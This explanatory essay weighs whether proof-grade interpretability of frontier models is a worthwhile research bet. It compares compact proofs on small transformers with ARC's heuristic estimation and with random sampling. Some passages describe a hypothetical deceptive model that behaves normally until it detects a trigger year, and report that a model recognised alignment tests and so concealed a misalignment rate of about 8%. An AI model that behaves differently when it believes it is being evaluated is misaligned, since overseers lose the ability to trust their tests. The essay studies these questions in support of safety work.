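# Whether proof-grade interpretability of frontier models is a worthwhile research bet

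## What proof-grade interpretability is and what is being bet on it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that uses the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out which computation produces the network's behaviour. Proof-grade interpretability, its most exacting form, requires an explanation precise enough to yield either a proved bound on that behaviour or a calculated estimate that passes a comparably strict numerical test. Researchers disagree about whether to attempt this for frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day, even though they share the aim of making those models safe.

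Proof-grade interpretability is attractive because ordinary tests show only what a model did on the inputs somebody tried, while safety claims are mostly about other inputs. These include requests from next year's users, odd requests, and situations in which the model could do real damage. Developers cannot predict the model's behaviour on these inputs by consulting a design, because they design only the training process that produces the behaviour. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future AI systems with human interests. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he argues that because nobody understands why a network works, nobody knows which changes in its inputs might make it stop working.

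*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with authors from across the field, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. Proof-grade work aims for the prediction, while much of the rest of the field would settle for the practical goals.

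### Inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, with some simple non-linear steps in between. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, which then stay fixed. The intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input. The computation is arranged in layers, each of which uses the activations of the previous layer. A neuron is a single entry in a layer's activations.

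Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate list of activations for each. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. For each token, the network scores the tokens available to that token, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in those proportions.

People can learn little from individual weights, so researchers look for larger units. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, uses features, which are properties of the input that a person can put into words (a curve, a car, a floppy ear), the weights that connect features, and circuits, which combine the two. His example is the image classifier InceptionV1, which contains neurons that respond to curves. But Sharkey and colleagues report that single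 neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads, the units that carry out attention. Researchers therefore have to find a sensible way to divide the network into parts before they can describe what any part does and test that description.

### One network, four grades of evidence

Such descriptions vary greatly in how much they establish, even for a very small network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) with one layer and one attention head to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which on average got 99.92% of all possible sequences right.

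The weights suggest that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. The attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by one. Attention is exponential in the score, so each number gets about 3.4 times the attention of the number just below it. Given 12, 50, 7 and 49, the network should put roughly 77% of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49, and answer 50.

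An explanation of a network's behavior can seem to fit and still be wrong because it leaves out part of the network. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this risk with curve detectors. The weights between an early curve detector and a later one look as though the first activates the second, but an unnoticed "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere in the network could cancel the effect. Researchers usually assume that no such component exists until someone finds one.

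In a **causal test**, the researcher switches off part of the model (called ablation) and watches what happens. If the proposed explanation is right, the order of the four numbers doesn't matter, so the part of the attention score that depends on position should have no effect. Gross and colleagues set it to zero, and average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. In a stricter version, the researcher switches off everything outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. Leo Gao of OpenAI relies on this kind of check in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Ablation is much better evidence than a picture, but the result holds only for the inputs tested and the replacement value chosen.

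ARC estimated the accuracy of the same kind of network with a calculation that follows the explanation above and approximates the effect of everything it leaves out. ARC reports that the estimates come much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds do. It calls this a heuristic explanation, a formal account that may presume quantities are independent until someone shows otherwise. That presumption is also the method's weak point, because the estimate has to change if someone later finds structure that the calculation missed. Unlike testing, the method must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, a rule that an ARC researcher sets out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026).

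A proof can't assume anything about the parts of a model that remain unexplained, so its bound has to hold even if those parts take their worst possible values. One of the proofs by Gross and colleagues guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%, averaged over the copies of the model, using about a four-millionth of the computation needed to run every sequence. The guarantee covers every sequence, including those nobody ran, but it is loose. It allows an error rate of 4.7% when the true rate is about 0.08%, so it overstates the error rate nearly sixtyfold. That hardly matters when the task is picking the largest of four numbers, but it would matter a lot if the errors were catastrophes.

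Proof-grade interpretability includes the last two of these, but the estimate counts only if it meets a strict standard of accuracy. ARC proposes that the estimate should be at least as accurate as random testing that uses the same amount of computing.

### How far random testing reaches

That is a demanding standard because random sampling, which means running a model on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results, works well and takes little compute. A few thousand runs give a reliable estimate of typical behaviour, and nobody needs to understand how the model works, though sampling does badly on rare failures.

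Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on inputs drawn at random from some population, and $N$ independent runs all come out clean. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^N$. At 95% confidence, the record rules out every failure rate that would have made it less than 5% likely, so the boundary lies where

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $N \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p \approx 3/N$. A thousand clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate below 0.3%, and a million cannot rule out a rate below three in a million. To rule out a failure rate of one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion clean runs.

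A model that fails once in a billion runs would pass a million-run test 99.9% of the time. If a service then sent it a billion similar requests a day, the model would fail about once a day.

The calculation also assumes that the test inputs come from the same population as the inputs the model will meet later. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC describes a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Three billion clean runs on present-day inputs would give no evidence of how that model would behave in 2032. A milder mismatch has already occurred in practice. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, reports that Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a misalignment rate of 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers partly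 suppressed that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

Checking every possible input would catch rare failures, but it is feasible only for toy models. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross said that four numbers with 64 possible values each make about 16.8 million sequences, which take about a minute to run. Each additional number multiplies the work by 64. Gross compared the time needed for twenty numbers to the training time of GPT-4, but the number of sequences ($64^{20}$, or about $10^{36}$) suggests that this is an underestimate.

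Knowing a network's structure could in principle overcome these limits. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a deliberately simple example. A detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one in a million inputs. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can multiply their probabilities to get $10^{-18}$. This takes about three million samples, whereas direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An explanation that identifies the parts correctly but gets their interaction wrong could therefore be worse than useless for this purpose, and a picture or a few ablations may not reveal the mistake.

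### The bet and the people who disagree about it

A research bet is effort spent now on a large but uncertain payoff, by people who could be doing something else. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls ARC's programme "an ambitious bet" and gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He thinks those odds are good enough, and they could be if success is valuable enough and the alternatives are weak enough. A project that produces sound results every year could still be a poor choice for the next researcher, if they would do more good elsewhere. Mechanistic interpretability has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, so there are now many more such choices to make.

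The main parties are these:

- Jason Gross and his co-authors turn explanations of small networks into proofs, and Gross now values the proofs mostly as a measure of how much an explanation has captured.
- ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable and is trying to replace them with heuristic explanations, which a computer would find and use.
- Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse-engineering for what it calls pragmatic interpretability, the use of partial understanding on present safety problems, with progress measured on concrete tasks.
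- Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that AI models are complex systems like the weather, better studied from the top down, and that the field should get fewer resources.
- Leo Gao, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, defends ambitious interpretability, the attempt to understand networks completely, with or without proofs.

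These people do not all mean the same thing by "understanding", so some of their arguments do not address each other's positions. Gao wants features and circuits that a person can follow. ARC expects that a full explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human, and wants an algorithm to read it. Hendrycks doubts that anyone could compress a model with terabytes of weights into something a person can hold in mind. That objection applies directly to Gao's goal, but it needs a further argument to apply to ARC's, about whether anyone could find such an explanation.

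People disagree about how much anyone has explained completely so far, and whether success on tiny networks tells us anything about large trained ones. They also disagree about how hard it is to find explanations. Christiano hopes that explaining a network will be not much harder than training it, but he puts the odds of that at less than even. Nanda's team sees no sign of progress on some of the obstacles. A third disagreement is about what a guarantee would cover. It can only bound a quantity that has been defined, over inputs that have been described, and it is an open question how much of what people mean by "safe" would fit. Even if the answers to these questions justified continuing the research, the parties would still have to settle how many researchers should work on it while other safety work is short of them.

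## The case for compact proofs

Jason Gross set out to prove things about neural networks, but came to care more about what he learned when he could not complete a proof. Proofs about large networks are very hard to get, he says on AXRP, but researchers who attempt them already learn which parts of a network they do not understand. The case for compact proofs therefore rests on the claim that a proof's length and the tightness of its bound together measure how good an explanation is, and does not require anyone ever to prove a theorem about a frontier model. Researchers can examine that claim on networks small enough to test exhaustively.

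A proof about a network's performance is compact if checking it takes much less computation than running the network on every input. The work of finding the proof doesn't count, even if researchers spend months studying the network or use a lot of computing power in the search.

### Why grade an explanation with a proof

Causal scrubbing is one of the stricter tests that interpretability researchers already have for their explanations. It randomises every part of the network that is unimportant according to the explanation, then checks whether the behaviour persists. Gross thinks well of it, but he points out that a useless explanation such as "the whole network matters" passes perfectly, because it leaves nothing to randomise. A researcher could rule that out by favouring short explanations, but then "it computes the maximum" would score best, which is short and correct but doesn't explain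 how these particular weights compute it.

Saying only that the whole network matters doesn't shorten a proof, because the prover still has to run every input. Saying that the network computes the maximum doesn't help either, because the prover still has to show that it does. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a worst-case ablation, since the prover has to assume the worst about anything unexplained and can't hide a gap by choosing favorable replacement values.

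The measurement also has a natural zero point. If a network is always right, running it on half of all possible inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50%, with half the computation needed to check everything. Running it on a tenth of the inputs proves at least 10%. This guarantee grows in proportion to the computation and requires no understanding of the network, so an explanation counts as progress only if it gives a better guarantee for the same computation.

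Gross also wants such a measure because AI systems will probably do much of the explaining. OpenAI had a language model label the neurons of another, and Gross finds it hard to tell how far to trust the labels. A system under pressure to produce convincing explanations might produce ones that sound right but aren't. If it has to produce a proof instead, researchers can grade the proof by its length and the bound it establishes, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

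### From every sequence to every pair of numbers

Gross and colleagues ran the main test of these ideas on 151 small transformers that output the largest of K numbers, with K = 4 in most of the work. They trained each network on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible ones. They worked out in detail how one network operates, confirmed that the others operate the same way, and wrote 102 proof strategies. To see whether the strategies carried over to other input sizes, they trained another 604 networks with K set to 5, 10 and 20.

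Each strategy combines a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights with a pen-and-paper proof that the bound is valid for any weights. The same proof therefore covers all 151 networks. These proofs are slightly less strict than the word suggests, because they treat the network's arithmetic as exact and leave rounding errors for later work.

The network has three paths from input to output. The attention circuit sets how much weight each number gets. The output circuit turns the weighted numbers into scores for the 64 possible answers. A direct path from the last number in the sequence to the scores contributes very little.

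**Brute force** ignores all of this and runs the network on every sequence.

**The cubic proof** uses one insight, which Gross puts on AXRP as the fact that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number, with everything else an error term. The saving comes from the way attention averages. Take the sequence 12, 50, 7, 49 and some wrong answer. Whether the wrong answer beats 50 depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each number in the sequence. (Attention also divides by a total, but the total is positive and can't change the sign.) Write $B$ for the terms that come from 50 and 49, and $g(12)$ and $g(7)$ for the other two. Then

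$$B + g(12) + g(7) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[B + 2g(12)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[B + 2g(7)].$$

The brackets on the right belong to the sequences 12, 50, 12, 49 and 7, 50, 7, 49. If the wrong answer loses in both, both brackets are negative, and it must lose in the original sequence too. It is therefore enough to check sequences built from a largest number, a last number and one smaller number, assuming the worst about their order. There are about 87,000 such combinations, with a few variants of each for how often the smaller number occurs. The count grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which gives the proof its name, and no longer multiplies by 64 with each number added to the sequence.

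**The sub-cubic proofs** are limited to two of these three numbers at a time, so they need an account of the mechanism. The attention score depends almost entirely on how large a number is, and hardly at all on which number comes last. The prover can therefore group all numbers well below the largest one and treat each as if it were the most damaging in the group. The prover can also find the worst case for each path separately and add the results.

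That last step can make the guarantee much weaker than necessary. Suppose two parts of the network respond to the same number, and one contributes +10 whenever the other contributes −10, so their sum is always zero. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives −20, which can never occur. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average contribution of one part into the other before taking worst cases. That change alone raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

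Most of the remaining strategies simplify the paths themselves. Attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. A standard decomposition splits this table into simple patterns and ranks them by strength. The strongest pattern, essentially that larger numbers score higher, is about 620 times as strong as the next. The prover can compute that pattern exactly and bound the rest.

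The table below lists the compute requirements and guarantees for K = 4. The last column measures how much the proof leaves unexplained, and smaller is better.

| Proof strategy | Operations (rounded) | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
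| Sub-cubic, attention simplified | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| Sub-cubic, direct path simplified | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, both simplified | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% | $2^{13}$ |
| Attention bounded without multiplying out its matrices | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |
| The same for attention and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% | $2^{13}$ |

The first shortening is well worth making, since it cuts the computation four-millionfold and lowers the guarantee by only 4.6 percentage points. The next cuts the computation by a further factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by 25 points. After that, the total computation hardly falls, while the guarantee drops below a third. Gross and colleagues never found a way to bound the output circuit with little computation, and in a network this small that circuit accounts for most of the total, so savings on the other paths barely reduce it.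 The last few rows are better read as a preview of larger networks, where the more computation-heavy methods would be infeasible, and the results are discouraging.

The cubic proof's advantage is clearer on longer sequences. For K = 20, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes about $2^{29}$ operations and finishes in under two minutes. It guarantees an accuracy of 94.1% for K = 5, 91.4% for K = 10 and 88.4% for K = 20. For these longer sequences, the true accuracy could only be estimated by sampling, and it is still about 99.5% at K = 20. The proof remains practical to compute as sequences get longer, but the gap between the guaranteed and true accuracy grows from under 5 points to 11.

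### Does the yardstick measure understanding?

Gross and colleagues draw two conclusions from the 102 strategies. One is that shorter proofs both require and provide more understanding. To measure understanding, they count the free values someone would still have to fill in by observation if the explanation's claims about structure were all correct. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each of 64 scores on each of 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000. The parts of the proof they could not shorten also covered parts of the model they could not explain. They knew that the output circuit copies the number it receives, but not how its matrices do so, and its share of the proof stayed long.

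Conversely, a shortcut that doesn't weaken the guarantee teaches us something small about the model. Replacing every row of the direct path's table with the average row hardly changed the guarantee, which showed that this path's output barely depends on what the last number is.

They also conclude that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. They tested this by holding the proof strategy fixed and comparing 151 networks. The attention table is closer to a single pattern in some networks than in others. The closer it is, the more faithful the explanation, and the higher the guaranteed accuracy tends to be. The effect is modest. In the strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness accounts for about 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy between networks, and a network one standard deviation above average in closeness gains less than 3 percentage points. In the other experiments,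 which used larger inputs, closeness accounts for 22% to 42% of the variation.

Holding the strategy fixed was important because, when all strategies are pooled, more understanding goes with *worse* bounds. The proofs that use the most understanding are also the shortest, and a shorter proof discards more information. Comparing two explanations therefore requires looking at proof length as well as tightness, unless the proofs are about equally long.

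A harder problem for this measure is that a bound may be loose because the mathematics behind it is crude. The table's 63.3% for a simplified direct path depends on a general inequality about products of matrices, which isn't specific to this network. With a cruder inequality and the same simplification, the guarantee falls to 0.0003%, or about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million. For a simplified attention circuit, the cruder method gives 28.4% instead of 67.5%. In both cases, the guarantee falls even though the explanation of the network stays the same.

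A short proof with a tight bound is very strong evidence that somebody has understood the network, since it's hard to see how else they could have found it. A loose bound is much weaker evidence that they haven't understood it, because the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, or the proof may have needed a better inequality.

### Noise that nobody can rule out

Much of the looseness has a single source, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Training produces the mechanism that the explanation describes, plus small deviations with no discernible pattern. These deviations do almost no harm in practice, but a prover has to show that.

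Suppose a network answers correctly as long as its total error stays below 5, and that 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically about $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$, which is within the limit. But a proof that doesn't work out the signs must allow for all 100 being the same, which gives a total of 10, so the proof fails. If the signs were random, the chance of all 100 matching would be about one in $10^{30}$. With 10,000 terms, the typical total would be 10 and the worst case 1,000, so the gap between them widens as the network grows.

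The real network shows the same thing with multiplication in place of addition. Its attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues took the main patterns out of each matrix and asked how much the remainders, multiplied together, could change the difference between two scores. For scale, the score rises by about 7 when a number goes up by one (1.24 after the network divides its scores by $\sqrt{32}$). In the network they studied most closely, they got these answers:

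| Method | Largest possible error | The same error in steps between input numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look at every entry | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the matrices, then use only the most the product can stretch an input | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch an input | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

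The true error is about a quarter of a step, too small to make the network confuse 49 with 50. The method that uses the least computation can only bound the error at 390 steps, though the inputs range only from 0 to 63. All four bounds on this harmless noise are correct, and they differ only because the prover uses a different amount of computation for each.

In a one-layer network the prover could simply multiply the matrices, and Gross agrees with Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, that this wouldn't take very much computation even in a large model. But every modern language model has non-linear steps between the matrices. The prover then has to consider all the ways those steps might respond, which brings the work closer to that of running every input. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation people could follow for why errors don't build up from layer to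 layer, so they name noise as the key obstacle. More research on the mechanism wouldn't remove the noise, because it isn't part of any mechanism.

Gross compares explaining a network to explaining how a person grows. A complete account would have to describe the processes of growth and also show that no molecule anywhere in the body acts like a poison, and some poisons kill in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers spend nearly all their time on the structure that is present, but Gross says that essentially all of the work in his proofs goes into error terms rather than into explaining what the network does.

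### Two follow-ups

One worry about the experiment is that it used a task people already knew how to solve, finding the largest of four numbers. The follow-up work studied networks that had surprised people.

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation from the same collection. The rotations and reflections of a square form one. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks to combine two members of a group. They concluded that the networks represent each member as a matrix, use their non-linear step to multiply the matrices, and translate the result back into a member of the group. They offered four lines of evidence for this but did not prove it.

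In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross returned to these networks and found that the 2023 account and a competing one from 2024 had both missed much of the internal structure. They wrote a fuller explanation, turned it into a compact proof, and obtained bounds for a large fraction of the networks they examined. Many of the networks for which the proof failed did not work the way the explanation describes.

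That is probably the best evidence so far that the yardstick works. Two teams had published mechanisms for these networks and claimed to understand them, and other researchers found the gaps by holding the work to a stricter standard. Where the proof failed, the network had often learned something else. But some of the networks where it failed may still fit the explanation, so a loose bound remains ambiguous.

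The other follow-up covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which the largest-number experiment left out. Most transformers have these layers in addition to attention, and use them to pass activations through a simple non-linear step. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal, Chan and Gross studied an MLP in a network trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Earlier studies had explained how such networks represent input and output numbers as positions on circles, but had not investigated the matrices in the middle, which look random.

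According to Gross on AXRP, those matrices are closely related. If you write their main components as angles, the angles on one side are twice those on the other. Together the matrices carry out a numerical integration, which finds the area under a curve by filling it with thin boxes, and each neuron supplies one box. The curve repeats around the circle, so shifting the starting point doesn't change the area, and the prover can treat every possible answer alike. Once the prover has shown that the area is positive, almost all of the rest of the argument follows from this symmetry.

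Brute force takes roughly as many steps as the number of weights multiplied by the number of inputs. For this part of the network, the proof takes roughly as many steps as their sum. With 1,000 weights and 10,000 inputs, that would be 11,000 steps instead of 10 million. This is about as short as a proof can get, since anyone checking it has to read the weights and the inputs at least once.

The bounds, however, are not very tight. Gross explains that the network's boxes overestimate the area in some places and underestimate it in others, and these errors largely cancel. He and his colleagues know where the boxes are but not why their errors cancel so well, so the proof can't account for the cancellation. He says that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he looked harder and found something he had only thought he understood.

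These networks are still tiny, and their tasks have the kind of symmetry that mathematicians are good at exploiting. Gross gives two reasons to think the work will transfer. The first is that the tedious steps for bounding the difference between the ideal network and the real one were the same in all three projects, so nobody had to reinvent them. The second is more speculative. He thinks the symmetry in clock arithmetic comes down to ignoring details that don't matter and treating similar cases alike, which any network that generalises has to do. A language model, for instance, should treat synonyms much alike.

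### What Gross expects for large models

Existing interpretability research does badly by this yardstick, as Gross acknowledges. For a frontier model, he expects that a prover could merge inputs that differ only in the capitalisation of a word and argue that the model treats them alike. He thinks most explanations more interesting than that would destroy the bound completely. He still thinks the research has done decently at discovering how networks do surprising things, and badly only at showing that a particular network never does anything else.

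This yardstick leads him to want methods that cover the whole network on all of the data, and more attention to the non-linear steps. Explaining one behaviour on a small selection of inputs shortens a proof very little, because the proof must still handle everything else by brute force.

His candidate in early 2025 was the crosscoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations, across all layers at once, as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The proof would first assume that the rewriting is perfect and then bound the error from its imperfections. The prover could skip running the model on every piece of text if it could handle each feature separately, but features influence one another, so the plan was to measure the interaction between every pair. That takes about as much compute as running the model once for each pair of features.

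Gross conceded that this might take at least as much compute as brute force. He also expected the finished bounds to be useless unless the dictionary had nearly as many features as the data had examples. The project was four weeks old, and he wanted the list of strongly interacting features, which would show where the crosscoder's account of the model is incomplete, even without a guarantee.

Gross says no one will ever get a compact proof about a model like GPT-4 as companies deploy it, unless the proof is little more than brute force with the near-duplicates removed. He sees a better chance if the stakes are very high and the developer is willing to change the model to suit the proof. Developers could train the model further to suppress noise that serves no purpose. Where one circuit's noise is another's useful signal, they would have to rearrange the network so that things which happen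 to stay separate do so systematically. He has found no fundamental obstacle to this, though he expects it to be very difficult.

AI systems could also write the proofs, aiming for short proofs with tight bounds. Filan worries that a person might learn nothing from reading the result. Gross replies that a short enough proof would at least settle whether an explanation exists, leaving the problem of translating the mathematics for the reader. He also says that if the goal is guarantees, it usually makes more sense to have AI write ordinary software and prove things about that software. He and Agrawal were founding a start-up to do this because they thought the models of early 2025 could already reason well enough for routine program proofs.

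Filan remarks that a compact proof of almost anything about a large model would be so powerful that he now feels much more pessimistic about getting one, and Gross says the pessimism is warranted. This is the weak point in any argument that compact proofs will lead to safe frontier models, because the more people could learn about a model from a short proof, the less reason there is to expect that they will find one. The argument for using proofs as a yardstick still holds, since a yardstick is useful even when the scores are low.

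### Whether proof is the wrong standard

ARC takes the noise problem as a reason to give up on proof. ARC funded the original project and Christiano helped start it, so the disagreement is among people with much the same goals. In ARC's view, a proof has to guard against coincidences that nobody has any reason to expect, and its heuristic explanations drop that requirement.

The measurements by Gross and colleagues support ARC on this point. A researcher who assumed the leftovers in those four matrices were unrelated would have had no reason to consider an error of 2,732. Gross and colleagues also suggest that future work might relax worst-case bounds into typical-case estimates.

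Gross's reply, spread over the AXRP interview, is partly practical. He began with proofs because he understood them better than weaker arguments. Mathematicians settled long ago what counts as a proof and how to combine two proofs into a third. Someone using weaker arguments has to decide when it's fair to assume independence, and whether that assumption still holds after combining several arguments.

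He also thinks that even a modest theorem can rule out a huge class of dangers, including ones nobody thought to list, if it is strict. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. This rules out every attack that lets an outsider run their own code on the machine, since such an attacker could make the browser print. A proof that unprompted printing is only *very rare* would not rule out these attacks, because an attacker will look for the rare case.

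This is a good example of what people would lose by settling for less than a proof, but it helps only where a proof is feasible. Gross and ARC agree that proofs are mostly infeasible for current large networks.

Their positions are not far apart. Gross interprets ARC's programme as proving what researchers can about the structured parts of a network and using probabilistic arguments for the noise, though he says this is not ARC's own interpretation. Filan suggested one version, which is to compute a random sample of entries from the product of the matrices and, if they are small, infer that the rest probably are too. Gross thought this was a great approach and was looking for a collaborator. It would require no assumptions about how the weights arose, since the only randomness would be in the choice of entries. But sampling can miss a single large entry, which is what someone worried about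 rare failures most needs to find.

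## The case for heuristic explanations

ARC's objection to proof reflects how hard it is, throughout mathematics, to prove that something has no structure. ARC gives examples from outside AI. Mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but nobody has proved it. Nobody can prove that certain cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data, behave as randomly as they seem to. In both cases, a short informal argument gives the expected answer by treating the digits or bits as independent and working out what would follow.

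ARC wants to use arguments of this kind on neural networks, including on the structureless noise that loosened the bounds proved by Gross and colleagues. The result would still be a number for the whole network over all its inputs, but it would be an estimate rather than a proven bound.

### Independence as the default

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, name a default rule for estimating the probability that A and B are both true. If you know how likely each is but nothing about how they are related, you multiply the two probabilities, and you revise the estimate if you later notice a relationship.

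Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability of about $1/\ln N$. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime, but if the two events are independent it is

$$\frac{1}{\ln N}\times\frac{1}{\ln N}=\frac{1}{\ln^2 N},$$

so there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ twin primes up to $N$. This number keeps growing as $N$ does, which suggests that there are infinitely many. Nobody has proved that either.

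The same reasoning gives the same estimate for pairs that differ by one, but it fails there because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The estimate for twin primes needs a smaller correction. If $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers that chance. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. Adding up the corrected probabilities for every $x$ up to a million gives about 8,250 pairs, and the actual count is 8,169.

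Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways for such an estimate to be wrong. By chance, there may be a few more or fewer twin primes than expected, and the method can estimate how large that error is likely to be. But someone may also notice a relationship that changes the answer entirely, and the method does not quantify that risk. For example, it would have assigned a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many prime neighbours. Anyone who relies on a heuristic estimate for safety therefore needs another source of confidence that no such relationship has been missed, such as a thorough search for structure.

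Finding more structure can also make a heuristic estimate worse, whereas adding a valid step never makes a proof worse. Someone who notices only that $x+2$ must be odd will double the original estimate, when the right correction is a factor of about 1.3, and so ends up further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues do not expect any estimator to avoid this.

Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites one for Fermat's last theorem that Erdős and Ulam published in 1971, more than twenty years before anyone proved it. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of Wikipedia's unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they thought convincing for more than 75% of the conjectures. They caution that they had no formal rules to keep their bias out of that judgement.

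Christiano and colleagues wanted to supply rules for weighing heuristic arguments. A proof checker takes a claim and a proposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. A heuristic estimator would take a claim and any number of arguments for and against it, and always return a best guess. They listed six properties that such an estimator should have, but knew of none that had all six. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates.

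### Estimating without trusting the sample

ARC now mostly calls such estimates "mechanistic" instead of "heuristic". A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure, whereas a sampling estimate is extrapolated from the inputs that were tested.

Mechanistic estimation can give a very different answer from sampling, and one that looks perverse. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and a rough calculation suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on a hundred inputs and gets a 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. In ARC's version of this example, a mechanistic estimator returns a hundred divided by the number of possible inputs, or about 0.0001, because it counts the hundred known outputs but nothing in the known structure connects them to the rest. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects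 there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator would return 1 once given that explanation.

This method would be a poor way to estimate an average in everyday work, but it makes sense for a model that may have learned to behave well when observed, because good behaviour on tested inputs is then weak evidence about behaviour on others. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer applies the same rule to the parts of a model. If two neurons are correlated on a hundred samples, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general. It may still choose at random which parts to examine closely. Winer and his colleagues admit that ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so every precise statement that uses the word is incomplete.

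How can anyone calculate an average output without running inputs? The simplest method, mean propagation, works out the average of each intermediate result from the averages of the results before it. ARC illustrates its weakness with a circuit that has three input bits, each equal to 1 half the time:

$$(x_1 \text{ and } x_2)\ \text{ and }\ (x_2 \text{ and } x_3).$$

In the formula $(x_1 \land x_2) \land (x_2 \land x_3)$, with independent random bits as inputs, each bracket is true a quarter of the time. Mean propagation treats the brackets as independent, so it estimates the probability that the output is 1 as $1/4 \times 1/4 = 1/16$. The correct probability is $1/8$, because the output is 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. An explanation, in ARC's sense, would include the fact that the brackets share the input $x_2$. More elaborate methods also track how intermediate results vary together.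 *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that a method that uses no samples beats sampling on wide networks with random, untrained weights.

In ARC's example of the catastrophe detector with three one-in-a-million conditions, knowing the structure cuts the samples needed from about $10^{18}$ to three million. To get this reduction, someone has to look inside the detector and see that it raises an alarm only when all three conditions hold. They also have to look at the model and its inputs and see that the conditions are independent.

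Three million samples, a million for each condition, give only a rough answer because each condition will turn up about once. A hundred times as many is still only 300 million, and each condition then turns up about a hundred times, so each probability is accurate to about 10% and the product to about 17%. The example mixes the two methods, using sampling to measure the probabilities and structure to combine them. ARC notes that someone who understood the conditions themselves could reduce the work further.

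### Why there should be a reason

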